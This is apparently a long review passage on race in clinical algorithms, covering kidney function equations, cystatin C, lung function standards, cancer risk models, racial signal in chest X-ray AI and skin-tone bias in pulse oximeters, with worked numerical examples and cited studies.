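| Creatinine and cystatin C with race (2012) | +2.5 | +0.6 | 88.6% | 92.4% |
| Creatinine and cystatin C without race (2021) | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5% | 90.8% |

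Before 2021, some hospitals stopped applying the race coefficient without changing the rest of the equation, which made estimates for Black patients about 7 points too low. Refitting the equation without race halves that error but makes estimates for everyone else nearly 4 points too high. The difference in error between the groups is 7.6 points with either approach, compared with 3.2 points under the race-aware equation.

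The refitted equation uses one curve for two groups whose creatinine differs at the same GFR, so the curve falls between them. Black participants made up 31.5% of the data used for fitting. The CKD-EPI group varied their weight from 0% to 100% and found that the error in each group changed but the difference between the two errors did not. How the 7.6 points divide between Black and non-Black patients therefore depends on who enrolled in ten older studies.

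By the 30% standard, however, removing race made the equation's accuracy more equal between the two groups. The race-aware equation's estimates were within 30% of measured kidney function for 85.1% of Black and 89.5% of non-Black participants, compared with 87.2% and 86.5% for the 2021 equation. Both sides of the dispute can cite this test, because accuracy rose by two percentage points for Black participants and fell by three for everyone else. More than half of the narrowing therefore came from worse estimates for non-Black participants.

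All of these differences are small compared with the error in a single estimate. For the 50-year-old man with an eGFR of 19.7, the estimate meets the 30% standard if his measured GFR is anywhere from 15 to 28, and about one patient in eight has an error larger than the standard permits. The test included only 14 Black participants with a measured GFR below 30, so it provides very little evidence about people near the transplant threshold, where the race coefficient probably mattered most.

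Small shifts in estimated kidney function can change the diagnoses of many people across a population. In a projection from national survey data, the 2021 creatinine equation classified about 620,000 more Black adults and about 3.2 million fewer non-Black adults as having chronic kidney disease. Williams cites a higher figure for non-Black adults, 5.5 million.

### A marker that doesn't need race

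Cystatin C is a protein that nearly all cells release at a steady rate and that the kidneys filter freely. Its level depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does. Hsu and colleagues found practically no difference (0.03%) in cystatin C between Black and non-Black patients of the same age, sex and measured GFR. Their equation using cystatin C, age and sex underestimated GFR by a median of about 0.3 points in both groups, and adding race did not improve it.

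They also tested whether genetic ancestry could take the place of race in a creatinine equation. The share of African ancestry, which had a median of 83% among the Black patients, worked almost exactly as well as the race field. These are the results for Black patients:

| Inputs besides age and sex | Median underestimate (points) | Within 10% of measured GFR |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 4.0 | 31% |
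| Creatinine and race | 1.1 | 42% |
| Creatinine and African ancestry | 1.3 | 42% |
| Cystatin C | 0.3 | 41% |

Williams takes the link between ancestry and creatinine as evidence of a biological cause. Hsu and colleagues are more cautious, because ancestry and race are so closely correlated in the United States that ancestry may also reflect the effects of income or living conditions. Hospitals don't routinely sequence patients' DNA to estimate kidney function, but they can order a cystatin C test.

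Cystatin C also has weaknesses. Smoking, body size and inflammation are associated with higher levels, and the test costs more and needs better standardization between laboratories. In the CKD-EPI test, estimates from cystatin C alone had the smallest difference in median error between the groups but were no more accurate for individuals than those from creatinine. Combining the two markers gave the best individual accuracy, with about 90% of estimates within the 30% standard in both groups. However, the difference in median error between the groups rose to 3 points, since half of the combination is still creatinine.

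### Testing the equations elsewhere

Both CKD-EPI creatinine equations rest largely on US data, and the pattern behind the race coefficient doesn't hold everywhere. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (An, Mokwatsi and colleagues, 2025) included 721 healthy South Africans in their twenties. The Black participants had slightly less creatinine than the white ones, 0.72 against 0.76 mg/dL, so multiplying the Black participants' estimates by 1.159 would have added an error. Williams replies that Black people in several African countries have less lean mass than Black Americans, for example an average of 47.5 kg in Ghana against 58.6 kg in the United States. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the coefficient describes Black Americans in certain studies and could give a misleading estimate for a recent immigrant from Accra.

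An and colleagues also applied the race-free equations to 9,691 participants in a US national survey. Replacing the combined estimate with the creatinine one moved about a quarter of Black participants to a worse disease stage, compared with 13% of other participants. The survey had no measured GFR, so the comparison can't prove which estimate was right, but it fits the CKD-EPI result that race-free creatinine estimates tend to underestimate GFR in Black Americans.

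The European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC) has a rival equation. *Importance of Creatinine Generation Rate in Estimating Glomerular Filtration Rate* explains its main idea, which is to divide the patient's creatinine by Q, the average for healthy people in the same population. Suppose Q is 0.9 in one population and 1.0 in another. A reading of 1.8 is then twice normal in the first and 1.8 times normal in the second, so a patient in the second population gets a higher eGFR. The equation contains no race term, but somebody has to decide which population a patient belongs to. For US patients, the consortium's researchers have proposed separate values of Q for Black and non-Black people, which brings race back into the calculation.

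Switching between the two race-free equations can change more diagnoses than removing race did. In An and colleagues' survey data, 8.9% of Black participants had at least stage 3 kidney disease (an eGFR below 60) by the CKD-EPI creatinine equation, and 13.8% did by the European equation. Among other participants, the figures were 6.8% and 11.3%.

*CYSTATIN C*, a 2024 review, reports that the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 CKD-EPI equation but without values for Black patients, on the grounds that Europe has fewer Black patients. In the US test data, this version underestimated GFR in Black participants by 7 points. Whether it does so in Black Europeans depends on where their families come from and how much muscle they have.

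Removing the Black coefficient also doesn't correct errors for groups that never had one. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* tested newer equations on 412 people with measured GFR, partly because the 2009 equation seemed to overestimate GFR in Indians. The 2021 creatinine equation gives non-Black patients higher values than the 2009 equation does, so it can't correct that overestimate.

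### The dispute over the coefficient

Williams counts 50 reviews, editorials and commentaries that called for abolishing the coefficient, and makes probably the fullest case for keeping it. Williams argues that a fair equation puts two patients in the same disease stage when their kidneys filter equally well, rather than when their creatinine is equal. The race-aware creatinine equation did better by that test than its replacement. The argument seems correct as long as creatinine is the only marker. Its weakness is that cystatin C alone gives a smaller difference between the groups than either creatinine equation, and doesn't require race.

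A related worry is over-diagnosis. If the 2021 equation sets the eGFR of Black patients too low, some of the 620,000 new diagnoses are in people whose kidneys work well enough, while some non-Black patients lose a diagnosis they should have. Supporters of the change answer that early diagnosis brings monitoring and treatment, and that Black Americans suffer a disproportionate share of kidney failure, so a missed case harms them more than a false alarm. Williams disputes that the newly diagnosed are ill, citing studies that followed patients to kidney failure or death. The higher rate of kidney failure might justify a higher GFR threshold for referring Black patients, but it doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

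A low eGFR helps a patient join the transplant waiting list but can rule out metformin, the standard first drug for type 2 diabetes, or newer kidney-protecting drugs such as dapagliflozin and finerenone. In *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*, Rungkitwattanakul, Evans and colleagues (2025) studied 300 Black patients at a diabetes clinic in Washington, DC. The 2021 equation lowered their average eGFR from 81.8 to 75.0, but only one more patient became ineligible for metformin. In a simulation of 10,000 patients, 196 lost eligibility for metformin and 117 for dapagliflozin or finerenone. Most of the real patients had fairly healthy kidneys, so the effect would be larger in a kidney clinic. Much of this effect disappears when the pharmacist adjusts the estimate for the patient's actual body size, as current dosing advice recommends, because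 many of these patients had a body surface area above the standard 1.73 square meters.

Critics object that the coefficient sorts everyone into two categories. ADLM, a laboratory medicine organization, questions whether a yes-or-no variable can represent race at all, and the equation did not specify how to classify a patient with one Black parent. Williams responds that only 1.8% of Americans describe themselves as Black in combination with another race, and that hospital records match patients' own descriptions in 92% to 99% of cases in the data sets that the review cites. In the comparisons described earlier, the records were worse, and sometimes fewer than half matched. Where records are poor, the coefficient raises the eGFR of some patients it was not meant for.

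The charge of delayed care, as in the case of the man with a creatinine of 3.6, did the most to change opinion. Williams answers that if this man's GFR really is 21.5, he is healthier than a white man at 18.6 and can wait longer. That would be convincing if the coefficient were accurate near the threshold of 20. In the CKD-EPI test, the race-aware equation overestimated GFR in Black participants by 3.7 points overall, more than enough to wrongly keep this man off the list. However, the overestimate disappeared when the researchers corrected for differences in how the studies measured GFR, and hardly any participants were as ill as he is. For a patient this close to the threshold, a cystatin C test or a direct measurement would be far more useful than either equation.

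### When clinicians read creatinine unaided

Every comparison so far compares one formula with another, or with measured GFR. The human baseline is a clinician reading a creatinine result without an eGFR. Before laboratories began to report eGFR automatically, clinicians could judge whether the creatinine result seemed high, or calculate kidney function by hand, most often with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which used age, sex and body size but not race.

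Any of the equations accounts for age and sex much better than a clinician judging creatinine by eye. Under the 2021 equation, a creatinine of 1.4 corresponds to an eGFR of 72 in a 25-year-old man and 39 in a 75-year-old woman. A clinician who applied a single cutoff to both would either miss the woman's disease or worry needlessly about the man.

In Hsu and colleagues' data, Black patients had about 11% more creatinine than other patients of the same age, sex and measured GFR. A clinician using a single creatinine cutoff would therefore have flagged Black patients at somewhat better kidney function than white patients. Compared with this baseline, the race coefficient corrected a real error but also delayed Black patients' access to specialists and transplants. The 2021 equation reversed part of that delay.

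But clinicians may not have used a single cutoff. Some may have discounted a high creatinine reading in a muscular patient, or in any Black patient because their teachers had told them to expect it, and such adjustments would seldom have been recorded. Others may have been slow to refer Black patients whatever the reading, a disparity that changing the formula can't remove. The accuracy studies can't distinguish these possibilities, because they compare formulas with measured GFR in research participants and involve no clinical decisions. To find out, researchers would have had to randomize which clinicians saw an eGFR, and do so before laboratories started printing it on every report.

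## Race as a proxy variable

The race coefficient in the kidney equations was a proxy variable, meaning that it stood in for something the developers had not measured, probably muscle mass in part. Race terms in other clinical algorithms stand in for different things, and the case for dropping a race term depends a good deal on what it stands in for.

### What a race term can stand for

There are at least four possibilities.

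- A trait of the body, such as muscle mass.
- Exposure to poor conditions. Lung function differs on average between racial groups, and *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, on cases from the US veterans' health system, considers childhood pollution and poor nutrition more plausible causes than innate differences.
- Access to care. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, suggest that race in the older calculator for birth after a cesarean captured a mix of clinical factors, income, education and access to health care.
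- The quality of the data. If clinicians record something less reliably for one group, a race term can partly make up for the gaps in the record.

A single race term often represents several factors at once. In lung cancer models, for example, race is a proxy for both exposure to carcinogens and access to care. The regression gives one coefficient for their combined effect, which may be wrong in another city or 20 years later.

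### How dropping race can fail

Removing race does little if other inputs carry the same information. Suppose 40% of white patients and 40% of Black patients have a disease, but doctors test Black patients less, so the records show it in only 30% of them. A model trained on these records with race as an input predicts a risk of 40% for white patients and 30% for Black patients. The developer then replaces race with the patient's neighborhood. The north side of town is 90% white, and the equally populous south side is 90% Black. The records show the disease in 39% of people in the north and 31% in the south, so the model now predicts those figures. The average prediction is 38.2% for white patients and 31.8% for Black patients, so 6.4 of the 10 points of bias remain even though the model no longer uses race. Adding other inputs that differ between the groups, such as type of insurance, would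 push the gap back toward 10 points.

Removing race can also add bias if an input means different things in different groups. In another invented example, a family history of a cancer raises a person's risk from 2% to 10% in both groups. The clinic records family history for every white patient but for only a quarter of Black patients.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
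| Family history in fact | 200 | 200 |
| Family history on record | 200 | 50 |
| Cancers among patients with a recorded history | 20 | 5 |
| Cancers among all other patients | 16 | 31 |
| Risk without a recorded history | 2.0% | 3.3% |

A race-free model gives everyone without a recorded history a 2.7% risk. If the clinic screens patients whose predicted risk is above 3%, it screens only the 250 with a recorded history and misses 16 of 36 cancers in white patients and 31 of 36 in Black patients. A race-aware model gives Black patients without a recorded history a 3.3% risk, so the clinic screens all of them and misses none of their cancers.

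### Family history of cancer

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* looks for this second effect in real data. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson used data from a study of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, about 69% of whom were Black. Most had enrolled at community health centers in 12 southern US states. At enrollment, participants reported whether a parent or full sibling had had colorectal cancer. The researchers counted new cases over ten years from follow-up surveys, cancer registries and death records.

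Black participants developed colorectal cancer slightly more often than white participants (1.5% against 1.3%), but fewer of them reported a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more answered "don't know" (7.2% against 4.4%). Among white participants of the same age, those who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of cancer. Among Black participants the ratio was 0.98, so reported family history did not help predict cancer.

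Zink and colleagues then built two models with the inputs of an existing government risk tool, such as age, sex, earlier screening and smoking. The race-free model multiplied the odds by 1.26 for anyone with a reported family history. The race-aware model had one term for being Black and another that let family history count differently for Black participants. Multiplying its terms together gives these odds, relative to a white participant with no reported history:

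| | No reported family history | Reported family history |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Black | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The race-free model underestimated cancer risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants, and the race-aware model was better calibrated for both. Black participants made up 66.1% of the higher-risk half under the race-free model and 74.4% under the race-aware one, so a screening program that dropped race would probably have invited fewer of them. The two models ranked individuals by risk about equally well. Among Black participants, the chance that someone who developed cancer had a higher score than someone who didn't was 60.8% under the race-free model and 61.1% under the race-aware one, compared with 50% for guessing.

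The evidence that race improved calibration is stronger than the evidence that poorly recorded family histories were the reason. Missing histories alone should not have erased the association between family history and cancer. If half of the Black participants with a family history had failed to report it, a true factor of 1.74 would have fallen only to about 1.66, because those participants would have been a small minority of the 94% with no reported history. Some participants may have named the wrong cancer, and chance may have contributed. Most of the change in who counted as high-risk probably came from the factor of 1.38, which Zink and colleagues attribute to several causes, including differences in screening, care and environment.

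### Lung function equations

Lung function testing uses race to define what counts as healthy, whereas the cancer model uses it to estimate the chance of disease. A spirometer measures the volume of air a patient blows out in the first second. The clinician divides this by the volume that a reference equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The standard equations of 2012 also used race and predicted smaller volumes for Black people. Their 2022 replacement, GLI-Global, uses one average that weights four racial groups equally.

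Suppose that the old equations predict 4.0 liters for a white man and 3.4 for a Black man of the same age and height, and that the new one predicts 3.77 for both. A Black man who blows 2.9 liters drops from 85% of his predicted volume to 77%, and a white man who blows 3.1 liters rises from 78% to 82%. In chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 80% separates the mildest grade from the next. If both men have the disease, the Black man's is no longer graded as mild, and the white man's now is.

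Averaging the groups in this way implies an assumption about why they differ. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) calculate in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* that the new equation moves the standard for Black adults 62% of the way to the white standard. That would be right if harmful exposures caused 62% of the difference. They cite an estimate of 26.3% from US survey data, which would put the standard in the example at 3.56 liters and leave the Black man's disease classified as mild. The true share may be higher, since no survey measures every exposure, but the 62% results from giving four groups equal weight, not from evidence about the effects of those exposures.

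The switch could change the classification of breathing impairment for about 12.5 million people in the United States. Whether a worse classification hurts a patient depends on the decision that follows. The projected effects include:

| Decision | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans' disability pay | $1.10 billion a year more | $0.52 billion a year less |
| Eligibility for firefighting | 754,000 adults lose it | 1.27 million adults gain it |
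| Place on the 2020 lung transplant list | Tend to move up | Tend to move down |

Most of the adults in the second row will never apply to be firefighters, and the transplant system has since stopped using spirometry to set priority. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the study's estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. The direction of the effects is more certain than their size. Surgeons may also be less willing to remove a lung tumor from a Black patient whose results now look worse, which could deprive some patients of a cure and spare others a dangerous operation. A 1978 US rule on cotton dust addressed the same problem in employment by requiring a race adjustment, so that employers would not reject Black applicants for having smaller lung volumes.

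There is some evidence that the new classifications are medically right. In a study at one center, *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, Black patients whom the new equation moved from normal to abnormal later had a similar course to Black patients who were abnormal under both equations. But the two sets of equations predict symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well. Adibi and Sadatsafavi also show that such predictions are a poor test. An equation that assigns everybody the same expected volume, whatever their age or height, predicted deaths better than either real equation, probably because older people blow out less air and die sooner.

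### The argument for using race in a patient's own decision

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, argue from decision theory that clinicians should use race whenever it improves a prediction. In their model a clinician chooses between treatments A and B. The clinician knows some facts about the patient, x, such as age, and may also use another fact, z, such as race. If the clinician always picks the treatment with the higher expected benefit, then

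average over z of max(benefit of A given x and z, benefit of B given x and z) ≥ max(benefit of A given x, benefit of B given x)

A clinician who knows z can ignore it and choose the same treatment as before, so knowing z can't make the expected result worse. The gain from knowing z equals the share of patients whose treatment changes multiplied by their average benefit from the change.

Suppose that two groups of equal size differ only in race, with a disease risk of 8% in one and 4% in the other, and that a drug does more good than harm for people whose risk is above 5%. If the risk estimate ignores race, everyone appears to have a risk of 6% and gets the drug. If it includes race, only the first group gets the drug. The second group avoids a drug that would on balance have harmed it, and the first loses nothing. This holds even if race is not biological and does not cause the disease.

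The proof assumes that the risks are accurate for each group, that the recorded outcome is the one that matters to the patient, and that treating one patient doesn't affect another. The records in the neighborhood example violate the first assumption, and a model that used race there would steer care away from Black patients who needed it. Organ transplants violate the third assumption. *Predictably unequal* distinguishes decisions in which a score changes a patient's place in a queue from those in which it helps a patient make a choice, such as whether to take a statin. The argument is much stronger for the second kind of decision.

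Race is only a proxy for other causes, as critics often point out, but a proxy can still improve a prediction. A more serious objection, which Jones and Cerdeña make in The EDU Ledger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*, is that doctors who use race lend legitimacy to the category itself. Manski and Mullahy answer that doctors will need to use race only until medicine has better measures of people's environments and genes. The proof doesn't account for this social harm, so it can't show whether the medical benefit outweighs it.

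Including race in a model may bring little benefit. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) compares race-aware models for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer with race-free versions, made by averaging each person's prediction over the racial groups. The race-free versions were badly calibrated. For example, they underestimated Black people's risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer. Yet at least 95% of people got the same recommendation from both versions. Most of the others were close to the treatment threshold, where by design the benefits of treatment barely outweigh its downsides.

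One unit of benefit in the next table is the value of treating or screening one person who has the disease.

| | Benefit of the race-free model, per 10,000 people | Added benefit from race |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 388 | 2.0 |
| Lung cancer | 158 | 1.8 |
| Breast cancer | 11 | 0.5 |

No racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 from the race-aware models. Coots and colleagues assumed that these models were accurate and did not refit the race-free models with better inputs, so the figures probably overstate the benefit of using race. For decisions like these, even a modest social harm could outweigh the gain.

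Race is most useful when treatment is scarce. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could get statins, using race would add about 80 units per 10,000 among Black patients, because many of the patients whose treatment changed would be far from the point where treatment stops being worthwhile. But the guarantee by Manski and colleagues that no group loses does not hold under scarcity, because treating one patient means not treating another.

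### When a person makes the final decision

These calculations assume that the clinician follows the model's recommendations. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) studies a decision-maker who can see a person's group whether or not the algorithm uses it, and already believes that the groups differ.

Suppose a doctor believes that Black patients' risk is 20 points lower than that of similar white patients, when the true difference is 5 points. A race-free prediction gives the doctor only the average for both groups. The doctor can correct a mistaken average but learns nothing about the difference, so the 20 points remain. A race-aware prediction gives each group's own average. The doctor's new estimate of the difference is then

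w × true difference + (1 − w) × believed difference

where w is the weight that the doctor gives to the data. It rises with the amount of data and with the doctor's initial uncertainty. If w is 0.8, the estimate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points.

| Difference between similar Black and white patients | Race-free prediction | Race-aware prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm decides alone | 0 | 5 |
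| The doctor decides with its advice | 20 | 8 |

Removing race from the algorithm eliminates the racial difference in decisions if the algorithm decides, but more than doubles it if this doctor does. The result depends on the doctor's exaggerated belief about racial differences. If the doctor believed there were none, race-aware advice would create a difference in decisions. The doctor must also know that the prediction already accounts for race, or they may adjust for it again.

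In an experiment by Gillis and colleagues, 1,241 online participants guessed how well people had done on a math test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, and the average score of similar people. For some participants that average covered both genders, and for others only the test-taker's own. When the profiles were weighted to match the real test-takers, participants who saw the mixed averages rated men higher, although the women had done better. The difference disappeared when participants saw gender-specific averages.

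The evidence for the theory is weaker than this suggests. The model compares people who are otherwise alike, and when men and women had the same ages and education, participants given averages for both genders combined already rated them about equally. Gender-specific averages raised the ratings of women, which made them more accurate but widened the gap between men and women. The results are also preliminary, and guessing math scores is quite different from treating patients. Hospitals could test the theory directly by randomizing whether doctors see a race-aware or a race-free version of the same score.

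### Race in X-rays

Developers can't remove race from a medical image the way they can delete a race field from a table. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that neural networks could identify patients' race from chest X-rays and other scans, which clinicians can't do. This raised the worry that diagnostic models were using race without anyone knowing.

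Later work suggests that much of the signal isn't anatomical. *RadDiff* (2026) examined a network trained on 15,000 chest X-rays and attributed its ability to recognize race largely to non-biological differences between the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that the patient's position is a major contributor. Technicians usually take the X-ray from behind if the patient can stand, and from the front if the patient is too ill to stand.

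A network that can infer race may not use it. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, models that diagnose a single disease contained about as much racial information as a network trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests they learned to rely on race little, if at all. Racial information was more pronounced in a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that developers adapt to many tasks.

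*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model was significantly better for one racial group than another at ranking X-rays with a finding above those without it, although the tests could have missed differences of several points. But each model used one threshold for everybody, and some groups' scores were higher overall. At one hospital, 107 of the models had significantly different false alarm rates between racial groups, and the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, 54 models had significantly different rates, and the median gap was 6. The pattern persisted when the researchers trained networks on racially balanced data, and even when they used a network that had never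 learned to read images.

A separate threshold for each race could equalize false alarm rates, but it would bring race back as an input. Lotfinia and colleagues describe an alternative by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray position. Position is unlikely to explain all of the racial differences, though. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only patients of similar age with the same position in the same hospital, 88 of the 117 models still had significantly different false alarm rates between races.

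### A test for designers

A designer who is deciding whether to keep a race term could work through three questions.

1. **What does race stand for here?** The designer can add candidate measurements to the model and see whether the race term shrinks, as Hsu and colleagues did with lean mass in the kidney study. Fitting the model separately in each group shows whether an input such as family history predicts equally well in both. If nobody can say what the term stands for, there is little reason to expect it to hold at the next hospital.

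2. **Can the clinic measure that directly?** If the invented cancer clinic took complete family histories, it would screen 200 people in each group and find 20 of the 36 cancers in each, without using race. The race-aware model found all 36 cancers among Black patients, but only by screening all 1,000 of them, including 800 with no family history. A substitute is worth having only if it is closer to the cause than race is. A postal code is another proxy, and patients may like it less. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries that Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe, 75% were comfortable with race as an input and 47% with a postal code.

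3. **Who gains or loses at the threshold?** The designer should count the people in each group whose decision changes, and then check whether the change helps them. A tool with several uses needs a separate count for each, because the lung result that raises a veteran's disability pay may disqualify a firefighter. Removing race doesn't always come out ahead. Two medical societies kept it in their calculators for chest surgery and fracture risk because they judged that the loss of accuracy would fall unfairly on underserved patients.

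## Measurement error in pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter does not use race as an input, so there is no race term to remove. But its readings are slightly higher on dark skin than on light skin at the same blood oxygen level. A reading that is too high can hide hypoxemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood, and clinicians often have no other measurement. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of emergency patients with chronic lung disease in which only 1.1% had an arterial blood test.

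That test is the reference measurement. A laboratory machine analyzes arterial blood and reports the percentage of hemoglobin carrying oxygen (SaO2). The oximeter's estimate of the same percentage is SpO2. Below, a "point" means one percentage point of either.

### From light to a percentage

The oximeter produces its estimate in four steps.

1. The clip shines red light (a wavelength of 660 nanometers) and infrared light (usually 940) through the fingertip, and a detector measures how much gets through. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light, and hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared.
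2. Each heartbeat pushes arterial blood into the finger, which slightly dims the light at the detector. The device separates this pulsing part of each signal (AC) from the steady part (DC), which depends on skin, bone and other tissue.
3. The device calculates a "ratio of ratios", R = (AC red ÷ DC red) ÷ (AC infrared ÷ DC infrared).
4. It looks up R on a stored calibration curve and displays the matching percentage.

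Manufacturers fit the curve to data from healthy volunteers, because tissue scatters light in complicated ways and the curve can't be calculated from physics alone. The volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while the manufacturer records R and measures SaO2 in blood drawn at the same time. Each company fits its own curve and keeps it secret.

Narayana Swamy, He and colleagues (2024) fed artificial signals to several oximeter models in *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones*. With steady signals of 2,000 millivolts in both colors, a red pulse of 13 and an infrared pulse of 20 give an R of 0.65, and the devices displayed 96% to 98%. Raising the red pulse to 28 gives an R of 1.4, and they displayed 66% to 76%, possibly because manufacturers have little volunteer data at such low oxygen levels. Over this range, the reading falls by roughly 3 to 4 points for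 each increase of 0.1 in R, so skin that lowered R by 0.03 would raise the reading by about a point.

### How pigment can shift the reading

Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs more red light than infrared, but this doesn't explain the error because the division in step 3 cancels it out. Suppose melanin lets through half of the red light and 80% of the infrared. The red pulse falls from 13 to 6.5 and its steady signal to 1,000, while the infrared pulse falls from 20 to 16 and its steady signal to 1,600. R is still 0.65. Narayana Swamy and colleagues confirmed this by placing filters of synthetic melanin in front of the detectors. The readings didn't change, except that two devices displayed no value with the darkest filter.

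Pigmented skin scatters light as well as absorbing it, and it scatters red more than infrared, so the two colors may travel different distances through the finger. Narayana Swamy and colleagues suggest that this could shrink the red pulse relative to the steady red signal, which would lower R and raise the reading. Melanin may also change the color of the red light. The lamp emits a narrow band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones most. The light that reaches the blood would then have a slightly longer average wavelength, at which hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less.

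Neither effect would matter if the calibration curve came from people with the same skin tone as the patient. With a curve fitted mostly to light-skinned volunteers, the oximeter converts every patient's R value to an oxygen saturation using the relationship measured in those volunteers.

Putcha and colleagues tested how skin pigment affects pulse oximetry in Hampshire pigs, which have both dark and pale patches of skin. As the animals' oxygen fell, the red signal changed less in dark skin than in pale skin. An oximeter on dark skin would therefore show too small a drop, and the error would grow as the patient's oxygen fell further. The experiment used a homemade sensor that measured reflected light, so the size of the effect may be different for a clip on a human finger.

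### How a biased device can pass an accuracy test

Regulators judge an oximeter mainly by its root mean square error, or A_rms. The US Food and Drug Administration describes it in the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) as the root mean square deviation between SpO2 and SaO2 over all paired measurements:

A_rms = √[ sum of (SpO2 − SaO2)² ÷ number of pairs ]

The root-mean-square error equals √((average error)² + (standard deviation of the errors)²). Squaring removes the sign, so a reading 3 points too high counts the same as one 3 points too low, although only the high reading can hide hypoxemia.

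Suppose that the limit is 3 points and a manufacturer tests two devices. The last row assumes that errors follow a normal distribution.

| | Device A, light skin | Device A, dark skin | Device B, light skin | Device B, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Spread of errors | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A_rms within the group | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Readings above 92% when SaO2 is 88% | 2% | 31% | 2% | 12% |

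If 15% of device A's test readings come from people with dark skin, its overall A_rms is √(0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 13) = 2.3, and it passes. Even if half of the readings came from people with dark skin, it would still pass, with an A_rms of 2.9. Reporting A_rms separately for each group would reveal device A's larger error on dark skin. It would not reveal the problem with device B, which has the same A_rms in both groups but misses severe hypoxemia about five times as often on dark skin.

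### Hidden hypoxemia in hospital records

In 1990, a few years after oximeters came into general use, Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin warned that the devices were less accurate in Black patients. According to *Update on the management of acute respiratory failure using non-invasive ventilation*, they studied 54 patients on ventilators, 29 Black and 25 white. Tobin and Jubran (2022), in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, recall that a target reading of 92% ensured a safe oxygen pressure in the blood in 91.7% of white patients but only 50% of Black patients. The sample was small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The errors also varied more in Black patients, with a standard deviation of more than 3 points, compared with about 2 in white patients. Jubran and Tobin attributed the problem to calibration using mostly white volunteers and urged manufacturers to collect data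 from Black people. Thirty-one years later, they knew of no manufacturer that had tried to adjust its algorithm.

Researchers published much larger studies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Narayana Swamy and colleagues cite one of these, by Sjoding and colleagues (2020), for the size of the problem. Sjoding and colleagues searched hospital records for oximeter readings taken within ten minutes of an arterial blood sample. Among readings of 92% to 96%, which look acceptable, they counted how many were paired with an SaO2 below 88%. Researchers call this occult hypoxemia, but this report uses the term hidden hypoxemia.

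| Share of acceptable readings that hid hypoxemia | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 11.7% (88 of 749) | 3.6% (99 of 2,778) |
| Intensive care in 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 17.0% (160 of 939) | 6.2% (546 of 8,795) |

These percentages are shares of readings, not miss rates, so they depend on how common low oxygen is in each group. Even an unbiased device would produce a gap if the Black patients were sicker. The studies also have a selective labels problem, because SaO2 is known only for patients whose clinicians ordered an arterial sample. But a difference in how sick the patients were is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In Michigan, the chance that a patient with an SaO2 below 88% had a lower oximeter reading than a patient with an SaO2 above 88% was 84% for Black patients and 89% for white patients. This measure doesn't depend on how common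 low oxygen is.

Other hospital studies mostly agree. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found more hidden hypoxemia in Black veterans on general wards. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, hidden hypoxemia occurred in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of those from white children.

Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry*, studied whether the error affects treatment in COVID-19 patients at five hospitals, where guidelines recommended certain drugs once oxygen saturation fell to 94%. They first compared oximeter readings with arterial samples in 1,216 patients. On average, the oximeters overestimated arterial saturation (SaO2) by 1.7 percentage points more in Asian patients than in white patients, 1.2 more in Black patients and 1.1 more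 in Hispanic patients. They then used this relationship to predict SaO2 in other patients, and found 1,903 who had probably reached 94% before the oximeter showed it or anyone started oxygen.

Nobody ever recognized the eligibility of 451 of these patients, 247 of whom were Black. Among the rest, recognition took a median of one hour longer for Black patients than for white patients. Part of this delay follows from the method, because the model that estimated when patients became eligible was built on the assumption that Black patients' readings were too high. The average overestimate is well supported, but the model can't identify which individual patients' readings were too high.

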